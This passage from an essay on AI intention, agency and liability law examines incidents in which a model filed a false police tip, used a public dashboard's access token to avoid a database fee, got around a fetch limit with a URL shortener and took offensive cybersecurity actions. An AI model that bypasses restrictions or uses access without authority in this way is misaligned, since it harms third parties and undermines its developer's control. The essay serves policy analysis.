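Davidson's idea that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another fits the case well. If the model had intentions, it filled in the form on purpose and misled the police without meaning to, much as the man who turned on the light alerted the burglar. Anthropic similarly thinks Claude was probably only producing example content for the task, though it says further analysis may change its view. The police department objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing, and both descriptions of the event can be accurate.

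### Whose intention

"Unintended" could refer to the intentions of the developer, the user or the model.

Nobody at Anthropic intended the tip. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Unless a false tip counts as destructive, the model did not break an explicit rule. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) mentions another unintended incident, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Better instructions could close the gap that the tip exposed, but they would help less with a model that doesn't stop where it should.

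The user may want something different from the developer. A customer who orders a model to break into a server intends the break-in, even though the developer doesn't. In another case, the user was a researcher at Anthropic, the model's developer. During the researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The researcher presumably wanted the data but had not planned to avoid the fee.

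The tip and the database look different if we ask what the model itself intended. Misleading the police didn't help the model complete its example task, but using the token was how it got the data. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. So the company didn't intend the model to avoid the fee, but if a language model can do anything intentionally, avoiding the fee is a good candidate. An experimenter could check by offering the same data for free and seeing whether the model still took the token.

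A model might also act on a false belief, like Davidson's naval officer, who sinks a ship by pressing a button that he expects to bring him tea. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of earlier incidents in which its models had taken offensive actions with possible real-world effects during cybersecurity exercises. A model that thought it was in a simulation would have made a mistake like the officer's. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This suggests that a mistake about the simulation was not the whole explanation, although the model may still have given some weight to the possibility that it was in one.

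Incident reports also need a rule for counting actions. If a model uses one token to send 200 requests, a company could report one unintended action or 200. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such cases involve one action or many, but comparing two companies' safety records only requires that both companies count the same way.

### Liability for unintended actions

A law could use the same words, for example by making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. Its scope would depend on how "unintended" and "action" were defined.

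If a court went by the model's intentions, the developer would be liable for the false tip but perhaps not for the database, because the model used the token in order to get the data. That would excuse the developer in the more worrying case. Going by the developer's intentions works better because it covers both cases, but it would also cover a break-in that a customer ordered, unless the law made the customer responsible instead.

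The word "action" causes a different problem. Suppose a model outputs a command that wipes another company's files. In an automatic loop, software carries out the command, but if a user pastes it in unread, she carries it out. A law that covers only a model's actions might make the developer liable only when the loop is automatic, although the model, the command and the damage are the same. That distinction is defensible because the user had a chance to stop the command, but legislators should make it deliberately rather than leave it to the meaning of "action".

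Foster's distinction between ability and authority lets us avoid some of these questions, because we can apply it without deciding what Claude intended. The token made Claude able to query the database, but nobody entitled to waive the fee had done so. However, the authority has to come from someone entitled to give it. Foster traces an agent's authority to the person it works for, but Anthropic could not have authorised anyone to run commands on a university's server. Computer-misuse laws forbid unauthorised access, but they generally apply to a person who gains it knowingly or intentionally, and in these cases there may be no such person.

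Legislators could focus on the developer's conduct instead. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care. A court could then ask whether it was careless to let a model operate freely on random live web pages, without deciding whether the model is an agent. A duty of care would not cover harm that occurs despite the developer's care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the CLAIM Act, Representative Lori Trahan's proposal to help third parties sue AI developers.

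*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and notes that agents can do harm during testing, before anyone sells them. The Philadelphia tip came from a test, so a law that covered only commercial products would not have applied to it.

### Rules based on harm, capability or spending

A regulator could also leave "agent" out of a rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that relies mainly on harm. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

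This avoids arguing about whether a program that helps someone make a pathogen is an agent. It also ignores small incidents that may be early signs of larger ones. None of the cases in Anthropic's October report caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage, though they showed that models will work around restrictions. The bill also doesn't entirely avoid the problem of defining action. When Claude used a URL shortener to get around a limit on its fetching tool, it arguably evaded its developer's controls, but someone could also say the limit was badly designed. Because the harm has to be foreseeable, evaluators still have to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested.

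A rule based on capability applies to what a system can do, whether or not it has done any harm, so regulators can act before an accident. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that focuses on the developers of powerful frontier models and leaves out most businesses that deploy them. But a business that deploys a model may be the one that puts it in a loop, gives it tools and decides which steps need approval.

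Training cost is the easiest criterion for a regulator to check. A legislature could regulate any model that costs more than $100 million to train, and an accountant could identify most of them without knowing about agency. However, training cost reveals little about what a system does after deployment. If training became ten times cheaper, a developer could build the same model for $10 million and avoid the rule.

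A rule based on agency can specify more precisely what makes a system dangerous. For example, it could apply to any system that takes more than a certain number of steps without approval and can spend money or change other people's files. That would cover a cheap model run in a risky loop and exempt an expensive one that only translates documents. But it would miss a model that gives someone instructions for a weapon in a single answer. It would also be easier to evade than a spending threshold, because a company could add an approval button that its customers click without reading.

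### Working definitions in law

Lawyers can reply that courts have always worked with contested words. Courts hold a company responsible for what it does without first settling whether it is really an agent. In an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, and a court can decide whether it covers roller skates when a case arises. Doctors likewise agreed on a criterion of death that suited their purposes.

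This is a good reason not to delay legislation until philosophers agree. The comparison works best for liability, where a judge considers a particular past event and can look at the logs, the instructions and the damage.

Leaving unclear cases to the courts works less well for rules that apply before a system is released. A tester deciding whether a product needs the stricter examination can't wait for a court, and a wrong decision may only show up after an accident. Car manufacturers also have little reason to redesign a car so that it no longer counts as a vehicle, but a software company can change how a system describes itself, or how often it asks for approval, in an afternoon. Legislators can reduce this problem by naming features that are hard to disguise, such as access to payment systems, and by letting a regulator revise the list as products change.
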